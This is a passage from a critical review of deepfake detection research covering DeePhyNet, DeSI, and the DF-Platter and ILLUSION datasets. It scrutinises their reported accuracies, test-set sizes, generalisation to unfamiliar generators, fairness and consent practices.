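For this paper the researchers enlarged the dataset to 8,960 fakes and named it DeePhyV2. They added a fourth method, Roop, which they describe as a diffusion model, one that makes a picture by removing noise in many steps. That label is doubtful, since Roop's public code appears to swap each face in a single pass. Each sequence again has 280 videos, and there are now 32 sequences: 4 with one swap, 16 with two and 12 with three. Those 12 are half of the 24 possible sequences that use three different methods.

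DeePhyNet takes 450 frames from a video and divides them into packets of 50. An image network, ConvNeXt V2, turns each frame into 768 numbers, and a second network looks for inconsistencies across the frames in a packet. DeePhyNet also reduces each frame to a single number, turning the packet into a short signal over time. Filters borrowed from audio processing then pick out frequency bands in that signal. These are frequencies over time, unlike those MD-CSDNetwork analyses across a picture. A last layer uses the results of both analyses to give the answer.

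On the order task, the image network alone reached 81.48%. Adding the comparison across frames raised this to 88.12%, and adding the frequency filters raised it to 90.54%.

Thakral and colleagues describe DeePhyNet as the first algorithm to perform all three tasks together. In their experiments, though, they trained the same design separately for each task, so one version could label a video genuine while another assigned it a sequence of swaps.

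| Task | DeePhyNet | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 93.33% | 90.74% |
| Attribution | 96.93% | 93.56% |
| Order | 90.93% | 83.50% |

The detection result is the least reliable of the three. DeePhyNet correctly classified 99.99% of the fakes but 80.18% of the genuine videos. The dataset has 100 genuine videos and the researchers kept 20% for testing, so DeePhyNet labelled about four of 20 genuine videos as fake. The overall scores of all ten other detectors match whole numbers of videos out of 54 (90.74%, for instance, is 49 of 54). If the test set was that small, DeePhyNet's lead is one or two videos. Its lead on order is more convincing because it is larger and 20% of the 8,960 fakes gives a test set of roughly 1,800 videos.

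Compression, however, made the order much harder to identify. Accuracy dropped from 90.93% to 64.54% with light compression and to 12.41% with heavy compression, where guessing among 32 sequences would give about 3%. Shrinking the frames from 224 to 128 pixels on each side cut it to 62.08%. Thakral and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which matters for a tool meant for social media because videos there have usually been compressed before anyone examines them. The earlier Face2Face experiment suggests that training on compressed videos might recover some of the loss, but they report no such test. The group studied poor-quality video separately in a 2024 article on low-quality deepfakes by Chhabra, Thakral and colleagues, listed in dblp's bibliography *Richa Singh 0001*.

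### Fakes from an unfamiliar generator

DeePhyNet learns to recognise four methods, but new ones keep appearing. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), by other researchers, defines closed-set attribution as the easier version of the problem, where every test image comes from a generator that was available in training. DeePhyNet's attribution and order scores are closed-set results. If somebody used a fifth method, the order classifier could not give the correct answer, because it can only choose from the 32 sequences it learned.

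Thakral and colleagues do report what they call an open-set test. They trained DeePhyNet on fakes from one method and tested it on the other three:

| Trained on | Accuracy on the other three methods |
|---|---|
| FaceShifter | 84.04% |
| FSGAN | 80.13% |
| Roop | 68.28% |
| FaceSwap | 66.35% |

But the task here was telling real from fake, so these numbers suggest that DeePhyNet can sometimes detect fakes made by an unfamiliar method, but not whether it can identify the method. The authors suggest that training on either FaceShifter or FSGAN helps with the other because both use GANs. That is plausible, but each figure combines results for three methods, including two of other kinds, so it can't confirm the explanation. They say that open-set generalisation remains challenging and that training on more varied methods could help.

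More variety would make unfamiliar generators rarer, but a classifier still couldn't name one it had never had an example of unless it got that information from elsewhere. It could still recognise that a fake came from an unfamiliar generator. *Face-trace* (2026), also from outside Singh's group, takes this approach with synthetic face images. It first rejects images that don't fit any known generator, then sorts them into groups that may share a source. An investigator could learn that 50 fake profile pictures probably came from the same unknown program, and identify the program later if a sample turned up.

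DeePhyV2 would also allow a milder test. Researchers could leave certain sequences out of training and check whether DeePhyNet still identified the familiar methods in them. Narayan and colleagues warned in 2022 that attribution models trained on single methods might fail on combinations. A detector that had learned each method's traces, rather than memorising 32 categories, should pass the test.

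### Finding the first post

Attribution identifies the software used to make a fake, but this does little to identify the person who made it, since all four programs in DeePhyV2 are available to anyone. In *DeSI*, Narayan, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) tried to find the account that first posted a deepfake on Twitter (now X). Their system doesn't examine which generator made the deepfake.

A user enters a search term, such as a hashtag, and can add a picture. DeSI fetches matching tweets, discards those without images or video, and runs a deepfake detector on the rest. If the user supplied a picture, DeSI keeps only tweets with a similar face. It then replaces each retweet with the original tweet, sorts the originals by time, and returns the earliest as the suspected source. A separate model uses four facts about the account, such as its age and number of followers, to estimate how quickly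 a tweet will spread.

For a controlled test, the researchers set up five Twitter accounts and published 70 tweets and 90 retweets under their own hashtag. Thirty of the tweets carried deepfakes, taken from only five fake videos. DeSI found every deepfake and every source. The test was easy because the fakes came from the test portion of FaceForensics++, the same collection used to train the detector, and all the relevant posts were available.

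Narayan and colleagues also ran DeSI on 10,000 tweets about Russia and Ukraine. They write that it correctly identified the sources, but also that the true sources were unavailable. Their manual check established only that the flagged pictures could be fake.

On real posts, DeSI could return the wrong account for several reasons. Twitter's search interface did not guarantee complete results, so an earlier post could be missing. The image search uses a face recognition network, which is good at matching a person but not necessarily a particular video. It might therefore treat two unrelated deepfakes of the same politician as one video, and DeSI would return whoever posted the older one. The first account to post a video on Twitter may also have copied it from another site.

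## How well do detectors work on realistic deepfakes?

The detectors described so far mostly had to judge clear videos of a single face. Videos shared online are often small or blurry, and may show several people or a face partly hidden by glasses or a hand. Singh's group made two datasets to test detectors on such material, DF-Platter in 2023 and ILLUSION in 2025, and used both to compare other researchers' detectors.

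### DF-Platter's small and crowded videos

DF-Platter has 133,260 videos of about 20 seconds each, and all but 764 are fake. The real videos, which Narayan and colleagues took from YouTube, show 454 people of Indian ethnicity. Set A holds nearly all the fakes, 130,696 videos with one swapped face each. Sets B and C have 900 fakes each. These videos show two to five people, two or three of whom have swapped faces. In Set B, people in the same video swap faces with each other, while in Set C their faces are replaced with those of Indian celebrities.

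Men and women appear in equal numbers of fakes. The researchers also labelled each person's apparent age, skin tone and anything covering the face. Coverings include spectacles, microphones, headscarves and facial hair, and about 90% of the men have a beard or moustache. The test of "occluded" faces uses all of Set A and doesn't compare covered faces with uncovered ones, so it can't measure how much a covering hinders detection.

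The fakes are fairly convincing. Narayan and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in computer vision to sort 200 samples into real and fake. The participants judged 59.94% correctly, with an average confidence of 3.9 out of 5. Their accuracy was about ten percentage points better than guessing if half the samples were real, but the researchers don't give the proportion.

### Why small fakes differ from shrunken ones

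Other datasets usually made low-resolution fakes by shrinking high-resolution ones, which merges neighbouring pixels and blurs the traces of the swap. Narayan and colleagues instead downloaded each genuine video at 720p and 360p and ran the face-swapping programs on both versions. At 360p, the programs have fewer pixels of each face to work from, and their errors are not blurred by shrinking afterwards.

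In the supplement to the paper, Narayan and colleagues report that a detector called Capsule classified 93.10% of 360p frames correctly after training on 360p fakes, but only 84.42% after training on heavily compressed 720p fakes. So compressed fakes are a poor substitute for low-resolution ones in training. But compressing a video isn't the same as shrinking it, and they report no test with shrunken fakes, which they would need to support their argument.

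Capsule's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.64 when the researchers trained it on 720p videos and tested it on 360p ones. The other five detectors also got worse, to between 0.53 and 0.61. It would be easy to conclude that small videos are simply harder to judge, but the supplement also has results for training at 360p. These are Capsule's AUCs on Set A:

| Trained on | Tested on 720p | Tested on 360p |
|---|---|---|
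| 720p | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 360p | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Training on small videos recovered almost all of the lost performance and did not reduce performance on large ones. Four of the other five detectors also had a higher AUC on 720p videos after training at 360p, though some of the gains are small and the supplement's figures come from single runs. The loss came mostly from the difference in size between training and test videos, which a developer can fix by adding small videos to the training data.

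### A detector that calls everything fake

Accuracy is a poor guide to these results because the test data contain so many fakes. In Set A, 330,360 of the 415,495 test frames are fake, so labelling every frame fake would give 79.5% accuracy. Xception's accuracy was 84.76%, about five points higher, and its AUC was 0.64.

One detector, DSP-FWA, behaved like that program. After training at 360p, it had an AUC of exactly 0.50, no better than guessing, and an accuracy of 79.50% on Set A's 720p frames. On Set B, it classified 99.78% of videos correctly.

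That last figure, 99.78%, is higher than it should be. Set B's test has 450 fake and 50 genuine videos at each resolution, so labelling everything fake should score 90%. But 99.78% is 450 out of 451, and the supplement's other video accuracies also match whole numbers of videos out of 451. The calculation seems to have included only one genuine video, perhaps because the program treated all the genuine frames as a single video. If so, video accuracy on Sets B and C is almost entirely the share of fakes that a detector catches, and false alarms barely affect it.

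This would explain why Xception, which Narayan and colleagues trained at 720p, had higher video accuracy on Set B with small test videos (89.95%) than with large ones (80.41%), even though its AUC for individual faces fell from 0.56 to 0.53. With the small videos, it was probably labelling more videos as fake, whether they were or not.

### What ILLUSION contains

ILLUSION is about ten times as large and covers sound and wholly synthetic media as well as face swaps. Thakral and colleagues used 28 generation methods and divided the dataset into four sets:

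| Set | Contents | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Face swaps and cloned voices, made from videos of 200 people | 689,032 |
| B | AI-generated pictures, videos, music and faces, with genuine counterparts | 661,930 |
| C | 21,000 pictures from two commercial generators and 24 viral face-swap videos | 21,024 |
| D | Sound clips and videos from social media, in 26 languages | 4,385 |

These add up to 1,376,371. The paper also gives a total of 1,371,986, which leaves out Set D.

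For Set A, the researchers chose 25 people for each of eight groups, defined by two sexes and four bands of skin tone. They swapped faces and voices only within a group. The 8,200 synthetic faces in Set B are balanced in the same way.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar fakes

Detectors did well when the training and test fakes came from the same set. DSP-FWA, the best of four visual detectors, had an AUC of 0.997 on Set A and 0.999 on Set B. The best speech detector had an equal error rate of 0.6% on Set A.

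Clips that combine sound and video were harder. Either part can be fake, which gives four kinds of clip. MRDF, a detector that examines both parts together, classified these shares correctly after training on Set A:

| Sound | Video | Set A | Social media clips in Set D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Genuine | 77.5% | 31% |
| Genuine | Fake | 44.6% | 10% |
| Fake | Genuine | 82.7% | 15% |
| Fake | Fake | 87.1% | 9% |

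Even on familiar material, MRDF missed more than half of the fake videos with genuine audio. Separate audio and video detectors, used together, caught 88.7% of those videos but correctly identified only 20.8% of the fully genuine clips. On the social media clips, MRDF performed worse than chance on every kind of fake, with either two labels or four.

Thakral and colleagues next trained detectors on Set A and tested them on Set B, then did the reverse. They call this a test of zero-day attacks, which are fakes made by methods absent from a detector's training data. The visual detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.53, so none did much better than guessing. Those trained on Set B labelled at least 98% of Set A's face swaps as genuine. When trained on both sets, three of the four had AUCs above 0.95 on each.

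This is an extreme version of the problem, however, because the two sets differ in subject and kind of fake as well as in generator. Set A has swapped faces in otherwise genuine videos, while Set B is mostly pictures of objects and scenes that a generator made from scratch. Testing on unfamiliar face-swapping programs, as the group did with DeePhyNet, would better represent an attacker who switches to a new program.

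Everything in Set C is fake, so a detector's accuracy there is the share of samples it labels fake. MesoInceptionNet scored 99.1% after training on Set A, but Thakral and colleagues recognise that this was because it labelled nearly every input fake. DSP-FWA scored 21.4% after training on Set A, 72.7% after training on Set B and 86.3% after training on both. They give two explanations for the rise from 21.4% to 72.7%. One is that Set B is "real-world data", but its fakes are synthetic too. The other, that Sets B and C both consist mostly of pictures generated from text, is more convincing.

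### Noise, compression and source tracing

The same flaw affects the test of added noise. Thakral and colleagues report a significant loss of performance on noisy versions of Set C. Three of the four detectors trained on Set B got worse, with DSP-FWA dropping from 72.7% to 58.2% at the lower level of random noise. But when the detectors were trained on Set A, noise raised DSP-FWA's score from 21.4% to 59.2% and F3Net's from 34.1% to 61.2%. Noise may have made these detectors more likely to label any image fake.

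The compression test on Set A includes genuine videos and is easier to trust. DSP-FWA's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.874 when the researchers trained it on raw video and tested it on heavily compressed video. Training on lightly compressed video worked best overall, with AUCs of 0.995 on raw, 0.996 on lightly compressed and 0.930 on heavily compressed video.

Detectors were also good at identifying which generator had made a fake, if they had trained on its output. DSP-FWA identified the face-swapping program behind 98.7% of Set A's visual fakes, and the generator behind 91.1% of Set B's pictures and 99.8% of its videos. Thakral and colleagues conclude that every generator leaves a distinct signature. However, only three generators made the videos, and one, ModelScopeT2V, puts a Shutterstock watermark on its output, so a detector could identify its videos from the watermark alone. The researchers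 kept the watermark to study its effect later, but they don't report a test without it.

### A large dataset with few real cases

About 43% of ILLUSION's 1.37 million samples have little to do with manipulated faces. They are everyday photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and pictures that four generators made from the photographs' captions. Set A's 278,400 fake videos are combinations of the same 200 people. These videos are still useful for training, since a detector needs many examples of each method, but the dataset has much less variety than readers might expect from its size.

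Fakes that people encountered online are scarce. Thakral and colleagues call Set C "Fakes in the Wild", but they generated its 21,000 pictures themselves with Midjourney and ArtGuru. Only the 24 videos went viral, and the paper gives no separate score for them. Each video would change such a score by about four percentage points. Set D's 225 video clips include 125 fakes of three kinds. If these are evenly divided, there are about 42 of each kind, and a detector that finds 12% of one kind catches about one more clip than a detector that finds 10%.

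Larger collections have appeared since, including *DDL* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which contains more than 1.4 million fakes made with 80 methods. Only 21% of its test samples come from the same sources as its training data, and that separation is probably more useful than the extra samples.

### Do newer detectors generalise better?

All the visual detectors in the DF-Platter and ILLUSION benchmarks date from 2017 to 2020, so their failures might only show that old detectors are bad at spotting new fakes. Work by other groups suggests that age partly explains the failures. *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.906 on five datasets that its detector had not trained on. That detector scored 0.951 on the second version of Celeb-DF, whereas the Singh group's MD-CSDNetwork scored 0.688 on Celeb-DF in 2021. Both had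 trained on FaceForensics++.

The improvement doesn't seem to require much specialised design. The detector in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) is a general image network with 0.03% of its parameters retrained, and it outperformed more complicated methods on average. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026), Pagon, Shen and colleagues retrained none of the network and fed its output to a linear classifier. This classifier reached an AUC of 0.797 on Celeb-DF++, a newer and more varied version of Celeb-DF, compared with 0.830 for the best specialised detector and 0.723 for Xception.

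Pagon and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmark scores largely reflect a general understanding of images rather than knowledge of forgery. That may go too far, because a general network could have learned cues that also reveal forgeries, and they trained their classifier on labelled deepfakes. Still, the result suggests that a high score on one academic dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

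Detectors do worse on fakes collected from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, along with sound and images, from social media and from users of detection services. Leading open-source detectors had an AUC 50% lower on these videos than on earlier benchmarks, a drop that would take a detector from near 1.0 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors and models retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that paid tools beat free ones on political deepfakes from social media, but that all of them struggled.

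*BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) is the most recent of these benchmarks and has the most recent fakes. It includes recordings of 496 people speaking five European languages and about 380,000 fake clips, mostly made with programs from 2025 and 2026. The best detector tested, SpeechForensics, which checks whether the lips match the speech, had an AUC of 0.80. That is too low to rely on, although detectors trained on BabelFake itself did well on it. DF-Platter and ILLUSION also show that detectors do better on familiar fakes than on unfamiliar ones.

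SpeechForensics also did worse here when the speech was genuine. On fakes made with KeySync, a program that redraws a speaker's mouth to match a recording, its AUC was 0.67 with cloned speech but 0.44 with genuine speech. No language was consistently harder than the rest, and SpeechForensics had an AUC between 0.78 and 0.84 on all five. This casts some doubt on Thakral and colleagues' emphasis on language as a reason for the poor results on Set D, where the generators and recording conditions also changed. However, BabelFake has no Indian languages, so it can't show whether language mattered there.

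### Balance, consent and access

A balanced dataset lets researchers measure whether a detector fails more often on some groups of people than on others, but neither Narayan and colleagues nor Thakral and colleagues report error rates by sex or skin tone. A 2023 paper by other researchers, *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, tested a method for making detectors fairer, using part of DF-Platter and its gender and age labels.

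Segna and colleagues found that most gaps in detectors' scores between demographic groups were below four points of AUC, but SpeechForensics scored 0.811 on white people and 0.747 on everyone else. The gaps also depended on the training data. One detector had almost equal scores for men and women after training on one dataset, but a gap of 3.6 points after training on another.

Segna and colleagues paid their participants and got their consent to make and share the fakes, while the Singh group relied on public videos. In ILLUSION's supplement, Thakral and colleagues answer the consent question with "not applicable", saying they collected no data from individuals, though they acknowledge that some people in the dataset are identifiable. Yet according to the paper's appendix, they scraped 25 YouTube videos of women because an existing collection had too few in one skin-tone band. The university's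 ethics committee approved both datasets.

It is also unclear who may use ILLUSION. Thakral and colleagues call it publicly available in the abstract, but in a footnote they limit access to academic institutions for research. In the supplement, they name the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, share and sell the material with credit to its makers, but they also require a signed form and forbid commercial use. The restrictions probably apply, since the researchers say they check each request to keep the data from malicious users. Segna and colleagues, who are academics, say they could not access ILLUSION's data to confirm its details. DF-Platter is also open only to academic institutions.
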